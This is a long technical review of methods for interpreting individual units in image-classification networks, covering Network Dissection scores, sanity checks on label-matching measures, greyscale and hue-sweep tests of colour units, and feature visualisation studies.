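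Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet trained on Places205, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts for which at least one axis passed the cut-off was 80% lower than for the original units. With partial rotations, the count fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

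The rotation barely changed how useful the layer was for classification. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a network on either the original or the rotated outputs. Accuracy on Places365 rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original outputs and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

These results are evidence against the view that a unit is no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. An earlier study had supported that view, and Zhou and colleagues give an example that may help explain the disagreement. One mixture's top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Someone who looked only at the top images could have thought the two equally good.

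The test compares individual units only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show that each unit represents one concept. A mixture chosen to match red might still match it better than any individual unit does. The count also depends on Broden's labels and on the cut-off. The experiment gives a reason to examine single units first, but each label still needs its own evidence.

#### A trap in the published results

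The published scores for the rotated networks also cover the first layer, but the units there are almost certainly mixtures of AlexNet's kernels rather than the kernels themselves. MIT CSAIL lists unit 74 as a red unit with an IoU of 0.11 at a rotation of 0.2, where 1 is the full rotation, and as "veined" with an IoU of 0.03 at 0.6. If the rotation had affected only the fifth layer, the first-layer labels would have stayed the same.

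At 0.2, ten of the 96 mixtures pass the cut-off, and six of those have colour labels. At 0.6, eight pass but only two have colour labels, although the best red score is still 0.09. Some colour labels are to be expected, because before ReLU a weighted sum of first-layer kernels is another kernel on red, green and blue, and most such kernels favour some colours over others. The 80% drop therefore applies to the fifth layer, and colour units in the first layer may not be as sensitive to the choice of axes.

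### Whether the score penalises a wrong label

IoU is only one way to compare a label with a unit's activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier methods into a common framework to test which measures are reliable. The framework represents a unit's activations as a list, with one number for each image, pixel or piece of text, and uses a second list to record where the concept is present. The second list can come from an existing dataset, human raters or another model, but nearly every evaluation uses a formula to compare the two lists.

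Their two sanity checks take a label that is correct for a unit and damage it:

- The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad.

A good measure should give the damaged label a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a measure if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They require this both for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

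The red unit from the earlier example shows how a measure can fail. It is active on 1,000 of 200,000 pixels, and the number of active pixels stays the same while the labels change:

| Pixels labelled "red" | Number labelled | Labelled and active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 4,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| Half removed at random | 2,000 | 350 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.132 |
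| Doubled at random | 8,000 | about 706 | 0.71 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Every pixel | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Recall stays the same when half the labels disappear, because the number of red pixels and the overlap shrink together. Precision rises slightly when 4,000 wrong labels are added, because a few of them land on active pixels by chance. Precision reaches 1 when the label covers every pixel, although such a label explains nothing. IoU falls in all three cases.

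Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the definitions here. In the table's terms, precision never dropped in the extra labels test on real units, and recall dropped for only 46% of units in the missing labels test.

Researchers very often show people a unit's top images and ask whether a label fits them. This measures only precision. Raters would have to accept "coloured object" for a unit that responds only to red objects, because the label describes every image they see. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels have this weakness, but the IoU scores don't.

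Accuracy, the share of all pixels on which the label and the activity agree, fails both tests. In the example, the original labels agree with the unit on 98.2% of pixels, nearly all of which are neither red nor active. Removing half the labels raises accuracy to almost 98.9%, and a label that applies to no pixels gets 99.5%. The difference between the unit's average activation with and without the concept is a natural way to test whether the unit responds to the concept, but it fails the missing labels test, so it can't show that a description is complete.

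IoU and four other measures pass both tests. One is the F1-score, which combines precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The others are the ordinary correlation between the two lists, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. However, the correlation fails the extra labels test when half of the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are chosen at random, as some studies do to save effort. With this sampling, the correlation drops for only 60% of units.

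Most failures come from concepts that are rare in the dataset. When a concept applies to more than 10% of inputs, every measure except precision passes the simulated extra labels test. Pixel-level labels are usually much rarer than that, and a specific colour may be too.

A good measure must pass the tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a measure is good. In a separate test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They checked how reliably each measure ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. They think the measures with a fixed threshold did worse because thresholding discards information about how strong each activation is. These results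 may not carry over completely to units in middle layers, because nobody knows their correct labels in advance.

### Weak activations and false alarms

A high threshold can also hide how often a unit responds to images that don't show the concept. Suppose a unit responds above some moderate level to 90% of 1,300 ladybird photographs and to 1% of 1.28 million other images. Only about 8% of the images above that level show ladybirds (1,170, against 12,800 others), even though the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly might all show them.

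In *Are There Any "Object Detectors" in the Hidden Layers of CNNs Trained to Identify Objects or Scenes?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet, then examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had described as object detectors. Even the most selective units missed many images of their supposed object, responded to many images without it, or both. They concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

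That conclusion depends on how "detector" is defined. A unit can pass an IoU cut-off of 0.04 and still be useless for deciding whether an image contains a particular object, so the findings of Gale and colleagues don't contradict those of Bau and colleagues. Gale and colleagues do provide strong evidence against the coverage claim for those units. The response claim can still be true, since an object may raise a unit's activation even if many other things do too.

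For a red unit, it would help to report precision and recall at several thresholds, from the top 0.5% of activations down to any activation above zero. The three-weight kernel's precision would be excellent at the strictest threshold and fall once the threshold was low enough to include yellow and magenta pixels, which would show roughly where the label stops being accurate. A correlation over the whole range would also reflect the weaker activations, but it wouldn't show which colours made the label inaccurate.

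Later versions of Network Dissection changed both the threshold and the labels. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe one that counts the top 1% of activations as active and gets its labels from a separate network that divides images into objects and regions. The new threshold doubles the maximum possible IoU for common concepts, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The labelling network can also add errors, because its mistakes look the same as false alarms by the unit. Feucht and Bau also report that removing a single "snow" unit reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%, which is evidence that the network uses the unit, something an overlap score can't show.

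### Units with several meanings

Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring label for each unit, which can hide the fact that a unit is polysemantic. Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels, half red and half wire mesh, and that each of these labels covers 2,000 pixels with no overlap between them. The IoU is 500/2,500, or 0.20, for both "red" and "wire mesh". Either label would be far above the cut-off but would leave half the strong activations unexplained.

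The combined label "red or wire mesh" scores higher, with an IoU of 0.25, because it covers 4,000 pixels, including all 1,000 active ones. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for such labels by joining Broden's concepts with "and", "or" and "not". "Or" can describe a unit that responds to several concepts, "and" can describe one that responds to red only on flowers, and "not" can exclude a source of false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues connect their two tests to these cases, since "red" alone is too narrow for a unit that responds to red or wire mesh and too broad for one that responds only to red flowers.

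Allowing longer labels can't lower the best score on the images used to choose them, because the search can always keep the shorter label. Broden's 1,197 concepts make about 716,000 pairs, before counting the different ways to join them, so some will fit a unit by accident. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing a label on one set of images and scoring it on another. A combination that still improves the score on new images is much more convincing. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether "red or orange or pink" describes three meanings or one range of colours for which the dataset has no single name.

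One can also describe each of a unit's meanings separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. PRISM collects text that strongly activates a unit, groups similar passages, and has a language model describe each group. A similar method could separate a vision unit's red images from its images of wire mesh. However, grouping images by subject could split a unit that responds only to red into "red cars" and "red flowers", making it look polysemantic.

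### Labels without human annotation

Labelling every pixel by hand takes a lot of work, and it limits the concepts to those the annotators had in mind. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, avoids hand labelling by using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scores how well each probe image matches each candidate label. CLIP-Dissect then picks the label whose scores best match the unit's activations on the same images. According to the instructions for the code, *CLIP dissect*, the concepts go in a plain text file, one per line, so adding "crimson" or "wire mesh" takes a few seconds.

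One drawback is that CLIP's judgements replace the correct answers. If CLIP rates pictures of tomatoes high for "red" and pictures of red walls lower, a tomato unit may be labelled as a red unit. The ratings also apply to whole images, which suits scenes better than small patches of colour. The program always reports a best match, even if nothing in the file describes the unit well.

CLIP-Dissect matches labels with units using a measure similar to one that passed the sanity checks with some settings and failed with others. This matters less if one treats its labels as suggestions. For a suspected red unit, one could score CLIP-Dissect's label on separate images with pixel-level colour labels, checking precision and recall at several thresholds. Colour is easier to test this way than most concepts because a program can compute the colour of every pixel directly, without CLIP or human annotators.

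## Removing the colour and sweeping the hue

When most of the red in a dataset comes from tomatoes, we can test whether a kernel responds to red or to tomatoes by editing the colour of an image and keeping everything else the same. Labels can't separate the two responses. But an edit meant to change only the colour usually changes other things too.

### Photographs and their grey copies

The simplest edit is to remove the colour altogether. In 2017, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet and for VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers. They took about 3,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object from one collection and 15,000 photographs of 15 kinds from ImageNet, and made a greyscale copy of each. For every convolutional unit they averaged the activation over all positions and then over all images:

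colour sensitivity = mean activation on colour images − mean activation on grey copies

A positive score means that colour raises the unit's activation on average, and a negative score means that colour lowers it. Most units scored close to zero.

The score depends heavily on how often a unit is active. The three-weight kernel outputs zero for any grey, so its score is its mean activation on the colour images. If red things fill 2% of the photographs and activate it at 0.5, while everything else gives zero, the score is 0.01. A unit that averages 5.0 on colour images and 4.9 on grey ones scores 0.1, ten times as much, though colour barely affects its output.

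Averaging can also hide a strong dependence on colour. Suppose a unit outputs 2 for red, 0 for green and 1 for grey. If red and green are equally common, its mean output is 1 both with and without colour, so the score is zero. Averaging the absolute difference between each image's two outputs would avoid this.

Converting an image to grey can remove shapes as well as colours. The conversion replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values that approximates luminance, so a red berry vanishes against leaves of the same luminance. A unit that responds to round outlines of any colour would then activate less on the grey copy, so it would look like a colour unit.

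Removing the colour is also harder to interpret in deep layers, because networks trained on colour photographs are much worse at recognising grey ones. Rafegas and colleagues found that VGG-M's top prediction was wrong for 27.5% of a set of ImageNet photographs in colour and 51.1% of the same photographs in grey. The network as a whole clearly uses colour, but a deep unit might stop responding to a ladybird shown in grey because the earlier layers no longer detect the ladybird, rather than because the unit itself responds to red.

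### A threshold that moves with the layer

Engilberge and colleagues counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the absolute value of its score was more than twice the standard deviation of the scores in its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer of VGG-19 exceeded this threshold, with small variations between layers.

That figure is steady partly because the threshold is a multiple of the standard deviation. If every score in a layer doubled, the standard deviation would double too, and the same units would pass. When scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 4.6% of them lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however wide the distribution is. A layer of 512 units would then yield about 23 "colour-sensitive" units whether colour affected the layer a great deal or hardly at all.

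The actual share of 7.1% would be about 36 units in such a layer. The excess suggests that a few units have more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce, which is some evidence for a distinct minority of colour units. Engilberge and colleagues found that the share of units that passed stayed about the same in deeper layers but average colour sensitivity was lower, so a steady share is not evidence that colour matters equally at every depth.

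The threshold also limits the share of units that can count as colour-sensitive. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a quarter of any set of numbers with a mean of zero can lie two or more standard deviations from zero. If the scores in a layer average close to zero, the method could never classify 40% of the layer's units as colour-sensitive, even if that many were. A fixed threshold, or one taken from an untrained copy of the network, would not impose this limit.

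### Why other indexes find more colour units

The index that Rafegas and colleagues based on a unit's strongest crops gives much higher shares, up to 40% in the first layer. In later work on VGG-M, the same group found an average of 32% across the network, while Engilberge and colleagues found less than 15% in every layer. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, offers the choice of images as an explanation for this difference. Planes and sheep have no characteristic colour, while the full ImageNet collection includes lemons, bananas and many birds that differ in colour.

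This probably explains some of the gap, but the threshold alone could explain much of it, since 32% is above the ceiling of 25%. The methods also use different activations. Engilberge and colleagues averaged over every photograph, including those that barely activate the unit, while an index based on the strongest crops ignores the rest. The three-weight kernel scored only 0.01 in the example above, but it would lose all its activation if its strongest crops turned grey.

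#### Colour units in CLIP

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies a greyscale test to the image half of CLIP. For each unit, the researchers found the 100 ImageNet patches that activated it most, turned them grey, and measured how much of the activation disappeared. The resulting index is 0 if the grey patches activate the unit as strongly as the originals and 1 if they produce no activation. A unit that is rarely active can still score 1, so this is a fairer test of individual units than a difference averaged over the whole dataset.

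The researchers also compared the hues of CLIP's colour-selective units with the hues in ImageNet and found a correlation of 0.965. They conclude that CLIP kept the hue preferences from its early training on ImageNet, despite later training on 400 million captioned images. But as far as is known, OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the start, so it is doubtful that this early training took place. A simpler explanation is that the patches came from ImageNet, so hues that are common there had more chances to appear among any unit's top 100 patches. Repeating the measurement on images with evenly spread hues would show how much of the correlation comes from the probe dataset.

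A second experiment used 495,000 images of colour names, such as the word "green" printed in red on a yellow background. (When prompted for the colour of the lettering on a white background, CLIP output the written word 81% of the time and the correct colour 17%.) Some units responded to a particular colour in either the lettering or the background, and to its written name. Such a unit for red could pass every test with coloured patches and still respond to the word "red" in blue letters. Describing it as "responds to the colour red" would be true as a response claim but false as a coverage claim.

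The researchers were surprised to find such units in CLIP's early layers. An early unit's receptive field may cover only part of a word, so the unit might be responding to a letter shape typical of one colour name.

### Sweeping through the hues

The greyscale test can show that colour matters to a unit but not which colour. To find out, Engilberge and colleagues made 100 images, each filled with a single colour. All had maximum saturation and value, and their hues were spaced 3.6° apart around the hue circle. They recorded the activation of every colour-sensitive unit on each image. A plot of a unit's activation against hue is its tuning curve.

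Most of the curves had one or two peaks, even in deep layers, where a unit could have a much more complicated curve. One unit in the last block of convolutional layers had a single peak at yellow. Another, in the third block, was highly active at both ends of the scale, which counts as one peak at red because the hue scale is a circle. A program that counts peaks has to join the ends, or it will miscount red units. A unit in the first layer after the convolutional ones had two peaks, at red and green.

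A unit in the fourth block responded to almost every hue except one. Units like this are easy to overlook when inspecting the images that activate them most, because those images would show a mixture of colours and colour would seem not to matter. If the exception were green, the best short description would be something like "not green".

A single peak can still be wide, as it is for the three-weight kernel. The peak's width matters as much for the label as its position.

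Engilberge and colleagues also checked whether their example units responded mainly to particular kinds of object. For each unit, they added up the activation over the images of each of 20 classes and measured how unevenly the total was divided, from 0 for an equal division to 1 for a unit active on only one class. The yellow unit in the last block scored 0.22, while most of the others scored around 0.12. Its top images were all of one class, and it seemed to correspond mainly to yellow buses. However, with 20 classes, a score of 0.22 means that no class can account for more than about 26% of the total. At least about 74% of the unit's activation therefore came from other classes, so "yellow bus" describes only its strongest responses.

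#### Units that stay silent

Some of the units that passed the greyscale test did not respond to any of the 100 uniform images. Engilberge and colleagues suggest that these images lack the shapes and textures the units need.

This makes sense for a unit that responds to colour in a particular arrangement. For example, the two-pixel kernel that responds to a border between red and cyan has zero activation on every uniform colour. It also has zero activation on a grey copy of the border, so it does need colour. Zero activation on a uniform field therefore isn't evidence that colour doesn't matter to a unit, because the unit may also need something else that the image lacks.

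The same problem affects units that respond weakly. If a deep unit reaches 50 on photographs but only 1 at the peak of the sweep, on a uniform yellow image, the sweep has covered only the bottom 2% of its range. Its hue preference might differ when a suitable shape is present. A tuning curve is much easier to interpret when it also shows the unit's highest activation on photographs.

### When a peak in hue is a peak in brightness

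Every colour in the sweep has an HSV value of 1, but their luminance varies enormously. With the standard weights for screen colours (0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue), the six main hues come out as follows:

| Hue | Red, green, blue | Luminance (white = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 0.21 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.93 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | 0.72 |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | 0.79 |
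| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0.07 |
| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 0.28 |

A unit that ignores hue can look like a yellow unit if we see only its tuning curve. For example, a unit that outputs the luminance minus 0.8, or zero if that is negative, gives 0.13 for yellow and zero for the other five hues, so its curve has one clean peak. It responds more strongly to white, at 0.2, but the sweep doesn't include white. In the same way, a unit that responds to darkness would look like a blue unit.

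Engilberge and colleagues had some protection against this because they swept only the units that had passed the greyscale test. A unit that responds only to luminance gives nearly the same output for a grey copy of an image, so it would usually fail. The protection is weaker for units that respond to both colour and brightness. Suppose a unit outputs the luminance plus 0.3 times the three-weight kernel's weighted sum. It gives 0.51 for pure red and 0.21 for a grey of the same luminance, so its output clearly depends on colour, and among colours of equal luminance it responds more to red than to yellow. But in the sweep it gives 1.08 for yellow, about twice its output for red. The unit would pass the greyscale test because of its response to red, and the sweep would then label it "yellow".

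The remedy is to use colours of equal luminance. To match pure red, one can dim yellow to about 23% of its full intensity and green to about 30%. Pure blue is too dark even at full intensity, so one has to add red and green light, each at about 15% of its full intensity. This makes the blue less saturated, so matching the luminance gives up some control over saturation. These percentages are intensities of light, which one must convert before storing them as pixel values. On these colours, the pure luminance unit's curve would be flat, and the mixed unit's would peak at red.

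Matching luminance is not enough, because luminance reflects the sensitivity of the human eye, which a network need not share. A unit that adds the red, green and blue channels equally also measures a kind of brightness, but its output would still vary across colours that look equally bright to people. It is safer to repeat the sweep at several brightness levels and to include white, black and greys. If the peak stays at yellow throughout and no grey produces a similarly strong response, "yellow" is a much better label. De Vries and colleagues used the same fully saturated hue circle, so this caution would also apply to reading a unit's preferred hue from their colours.

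Another option is to take the colour axes from the network's own training images. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (Flachot) used the principal components of ImageNet's pixel colours, which are the directions in which those colours vary most. One component runs roughly from dark to light, and the other two carry colour. The first-layer kernels of AlexNet fell into two groups of about equal size, one responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to light and dark. The study covered 35 separately trained copies of the network, so this division isn't an accident of one training run. The kernels' two preferred directions in colour space, however, were visible only after pooling the kernels of all 35 copies.

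### A network with a known task

Nobody knows in advance which properties the units of a network trained on photographs should respond to, so it is hard to check whether tuning curves identify the right ones. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built a small case in which the relevant property is known. Their images are greyscale, so the experiment tests brightness rather than colour, but the method is the same.

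Each image shows one uniform grey circle among 50 to 70 small squares of random brightness. The task is to sort the images into three classes by the circle's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. The classes are deliberately scrambled, so a network that only distinguished dark from light would do badly. For example, one class covers 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. The larger of two networks was right 98.2% of the time, and the smaller one, which has only 16 convolutional units, was right 91.7% of the time. Always giving the same answer would score 35.3%.

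Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy measured a unit's tuning curve by showing the small network many images with circles at each brightness and averaging the unit's activation over positions and images. The units of an intermediate layer each responded to a particular range of brightness, and these ranges corresponded to parts of the scrambled classes. This is good evidence that tuning curves can recover structure that a network needs for its task. It is not a full test, because the experimenters knew what the network had to compute but not which units would compute which parts.

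They also plotted each image as a separate dot behind the average. This is useful because the circles' radii ranged from 16 to 42 pixels, so the largest had about seven times the area of the smallest. If a unit responds to the inside of the circle, its mean activation over positions could vary sevenfold at the same brightness. An average curve alone would hide this variation, as would an average hue curve measured on images with varied shapes.

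After training on images with all the pixels shuffled, which destroys the circle's outline, the larger network still reached 97.6%, but the smaller one fell to 84.5%. Brightness alone was nearly enough for the larger network, while the smaller one relied partly on shape.

### Discs and bars

Flachot criticises uniform images for having no contrast between colours, so a unit tuned to coloured edges will barely respond to them. The 2018 study of AlexNet therefore used coloured discs on a grey background. The discs gave clear results in the early layers, but units in deeper layers responded to them much less.

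However, the study's finding that responses to colour weaken with depth depends on the measure. Flachot's later summary emphasises a marked increase in the last convolutional layer's response to coloured discs relative to grey ones. Both can be true if the activations were small but colour changed them by a large proportion. But when a disc barely activates a unit, even a large ratio between the responses to coloured and grey discs is weak evidence about how the unit responds to photographs.

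Bars are another classic stimulus from research on animal vision. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) tests how well they locate the part of the image that affects each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Fu showed the units 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, angles and positions, and added up the bars that produced strong responses to make a map. Fu then compared this map with one calculated from the network's internal connections and the natural images that activated each unit most strongly.

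In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal positions of the two maps' centres had a correlation of 0.81. The agreement dropped quickly in deeper layers, and VGG-16 showed a similar decline. ResNet-18's results went up and down from layer to layer, possibly because some of its connections skip layers.

The main reason seems to be that bars hardly activate deep units. In AlexNet, a unit's response to its best black or white bar was usually less than half its average response to its ten strongest natural images, and many units gave no positive response to any bar. Fu then added bars in six colours on a neutral background, which brought the total to 135,936. For some units, these located the sensitive area much more accurately. One third-layer unit responds to a magenta spot near the centre of its field. Black and white bars placed its sensitive area on the wrong side, and magenta bars corrected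 this. But the coloured bars did not change the overall decline with depth, and no AlexNet unit responded as strongly to any bar as to its best natural image.

These results make it risky to conclude that a deep unit doesn't respond to a colour just because it doesn't respond to simple shapes in that colour. A response to the shapes is more informative, but a unit that responds weakly to a red bar may respond strongly to something else.

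#### Swapping the colour channels

Fu also devised a colour test for ordinary photographs. It puts the red, green and blue channels of an image in all six possible orders, so a red apple may become green or blue while the scene stays recognisable. The colour rotation index is the standard deviation of a unit's responses to the six versions of a photograph, averaged over 1,000 photographs and divided by the standard deviation of its responses to the 1,000 originals.

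The three-weight kernel gives 1 for pure red and 0 for pure green or blue, so its six responses to a red patch are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A unit that adds the channels equally gives the same output all six times, so its index is 0. This is an advantage over the greyscale comparison, which could mistake such a unit for a colour unit because a grey copy of a blue area has a lower channel sum than the original. However, swapping the channels changes luminance (pure red turned green becomes more than three times as bright), so a unit that responds to luminance would have an index above 0.

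Units with a higher index tended to gain more from coloured bars. The index did not predict whether black and white bars could locate a unit's field, which suggests that colour was only part of what those bars lacked.

### Recolouring a unit's own best image

If a deep unit needs a complicated shape to respond, one can start from an image that already contains that shape. Flachot and Gegenfurtner used the patch that activated each unit most strongly. A clustering program divided the patch into segments of similar colour, such as a flower and the leaves behind it. They then changed each segment's hue and strength of colour separately, keeping its pattern of light and dark, and recorded the unit's activation. They found the same overall patterns in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

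Working segment by segment shows which part of the image has to have which colour. Some deep units responded to as many as three hues, each in a different segment. Others responded to two hues in the same segment, and the second was usually opposite the first on the hue circle. Neither kind of unit fits a name like "red detector". In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) measured colour tuning with ImageNet images and synthetic versions of them, and also found colour and shape strongly entangled in the deeper layers. When a unit's responses to colour and shape are entangled, a claim about hue is incomplete unless it names the shape on which the hue appeared.

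The preferred hues were spread widely in the early layers of the three networks and narrowed with depth to a line from blue to orange. The progression is nearly the reverse in the monkey's visual system, from two preferred colour axes at an early stage to a wide range of hues later. The narrowing in the networks may be due to the photographs as much as to the networks' tasks. Rafegas and colleagues note that the hues preferred by colour-selective units coincide with colour biases in ImageNet, and the top patches also came from ImageNet.

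The way the patches were selected also biases the sweep towards the original hue. With its original colours, each patch activated the unit more strongly than did more than a million others, so most changes to it would lower the activation. The original hue therefore looks like the preferred one even if the unit would respond slightly more to another hue on a different patch. Repeating the procedure on several patches per unit, including moderately activating ones, would help reduce this bias.

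Comparing a wrong hue with no hue is safer, since both are changes to the same patch. Flachot reports that a segment in the wrong hue was likely to activate a unit less than the same segment in grey. The three-weight kernel behaves similarly before ReLU, giving 1 for red, 0 for grey and −1 for cyan. For units like this, grey is midway between the preferred colour and its opposite, so a greyscale test underestimates how much colour matters.

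Recolouring the images also affected classification accuracy, which was highest with the colours to which the units responded most strongly. Accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90° from the original, and was then worse than for grey versions of the same images. The minimum may be at 90° rather than 180° partly because units with two opposite preferred hues would respond again at 180°. Images that activated colour-sensitive units were more likely to be misclassified after recolouring, as expected if the network relies on those units. But a new hue changes the activations of many units at once, so the misclassifications can't show that any particular unit is responsible. Showing that requires changing the unit itself while leaving the image unchanged.

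## Checking a label with generated images

Recolouring tests a unit only on variations of existing photographs, but researchers can also make new images. In feature visualisation, a program builds an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, and people then interpret the result. In text-to-image verification, researchers start with a proposed label, generate images of the concept it names, and record whether the unit responds.

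### Following the gradient

Feature visualisation usually starts from random noise. For each pixel value, the program calculates how much the unit's activation would change if that value rose slightly. Together, these numbers form the gradient. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and repeats.

For the three-weight kernel, the gradient is the weights, (1, −0.5, −0.5). If the program starts from mid-grey and adds 0.1 times the gradient at each step, the first step gives (0.6, 0.45, 0.45) and an activation of 0.15. After ten steps, the picture is pure red, (1, 0, 0), and the activation is 1.

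The version of this kernel with a bias of −0.5 produces the same picture, as long as the program uses the weighted sum before ReLU. (After ReLU, the output is zero for mid-grey and all similar colours, so there is no gradient to follow.) But the first kernel responds to yellow and magenta, while the second doesn't. The picture shows only where the activation peaks, so it can't establish a coverage claim.

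### What regularisation adds

In deep networks, changing the pixels freely often produces images that look like noise to people, even though they activate the unit strongly. Most methods therefore add a regulariser, which is a penalty or restriction that favours natural-looking images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, review the main ones. Each contributes something to the picture that did not come from the unit:

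| Technique | What it does | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Even patches of colour |
| Blurring | Blurs the image during the search | Soft edges and little fine texture |
| Random transformations | Shifts or crops the image at each step | Patterns that survive such changes |
| Fourier preconditioning | Builds the image from waves, scaled to suit natural images | A natural balance of coarse and fine detail |
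| MACO | Fixes the strength of each wave at a typical image's level and changes only its position | The same balance, with less freedom to depart from it |
| Generative model | Searches only among images that a trained generator can produce | Realistic detail from the generator's own training |

Görgün and colleagues consider the last of these especially hard to interpret, because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator.

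Regularisers can also change colours. Suppose we penalise the three-weight kernel's picture for its squared distance from mid-grey. At one strength of penalty, the search stops at (0.8, 0.35, 0.35), a duller red. Someone might conclude that the unit responds most to muted reds, although pure red would activate it more. A smoothness penalty is worse for the two-pixel kernel that responds to a border between red and cyan, because it penalises the contrast that activates the kernel. If the penalty is strong enough, the search produces a uniform picture, for which the kernel's activation is zero.

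### Whether the pictures help people

Some researchers have argued that visualisations isolate what causes a response, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause. For example, a dog's eye usually appears with a dog's face, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether this advantage helps people predict a unit's behaviour. They sampled units from nine layers of InceptionV1 and found photographs that activated each one strongly. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, placing it where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate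 it more, so guessing would be correct half the time.

In all, 323 crowd workers took part, and the analysis used 50 for each type of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task to estimate how well an engaged expert could perform.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four visualisations | 67% | 68% |
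| Photographs, blurred except for an important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the visualisations helped a little but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered would have scored 63% without any reference images. In the same group's earlier task, where people told strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones, photographs were the better references. Neither experiment supports the idea that visualisations have a causal advantage.

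Accuracy varied a lot between units. One of the easiest units had a feature, presumably yellow and black, that was fairly easy to spot in both the reference and test images. People also tended to be more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation.

However, the task isn't a good test of responses to plain colour. The covering square had the average colour of the pixels beneath it, so a square over a red wall would also be red. For the three-weight kernel, covering any part of an image this way doesn't change the average weighted sum. Squares of a contrasting colour would be better for testing a suspected red unit, although they would add an edge and a new colour to the image.

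### How networks respond to the pictures

A visualisation is also less informative if the network processes it very differently from photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared photographs of five dog breeds with pictures generated to activate the five corresponding output units, using the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. In a two-dimensional plot of the layer's activations, the photographs formed five separate clusters, but the pictures made with Fourier preconditioning all fell at about the same point, away from any photographs. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only weak evidence.

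Their classification results are more convincing. Across ImageNet's classes, ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of the Fourier pictures and 29% of the MACO pictures to the intended class, although the method had raised that class's score. Apparently the pictures often raised other classes' scores even more.

For 90 units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also compared the generated pictures with each unit's 50 most strongly activating photographs. A Fourier picture activated the unit more than one of these photographs did about 31% of the time, and a MACO picture about 26% of the time. The generated pictures were supposed to show what activates a unit most, but they usually activated it less than its best photographs did. This may be because the regularisers rule out many images that would activate the unit more.

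All these failures are unintentional, but people can also make visualisations misleading on purpose.

### VITAL and its user studies

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, builds an image whose activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most.

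VITAL compares the distributions by sorting each channel's activations and matching them by rank. If a channel has activations of 0, 5, 5 and 5 at four positions in the generated image, and 0, 0, 1 and 5 in the references, the second and third ranks differ, so the method reduces the generated image's activations at those ranks. This discourages the repeated patterns that are common in older visualisations. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, so that background such as the grass behind a bird has less influence on the picture of a beak unit.

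The result is easier to recognise, but it comes from the top-activating images, so it is not independent evidence for a label based on them. If those images all show ladybirds, the picture will probably show a ladybird too, even if the colour red alone is enough to activate the unit. The choice of references also matters. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references in tests on output units, the share of pictures in which CLIP identified the intended class fell from 67% to 47%.

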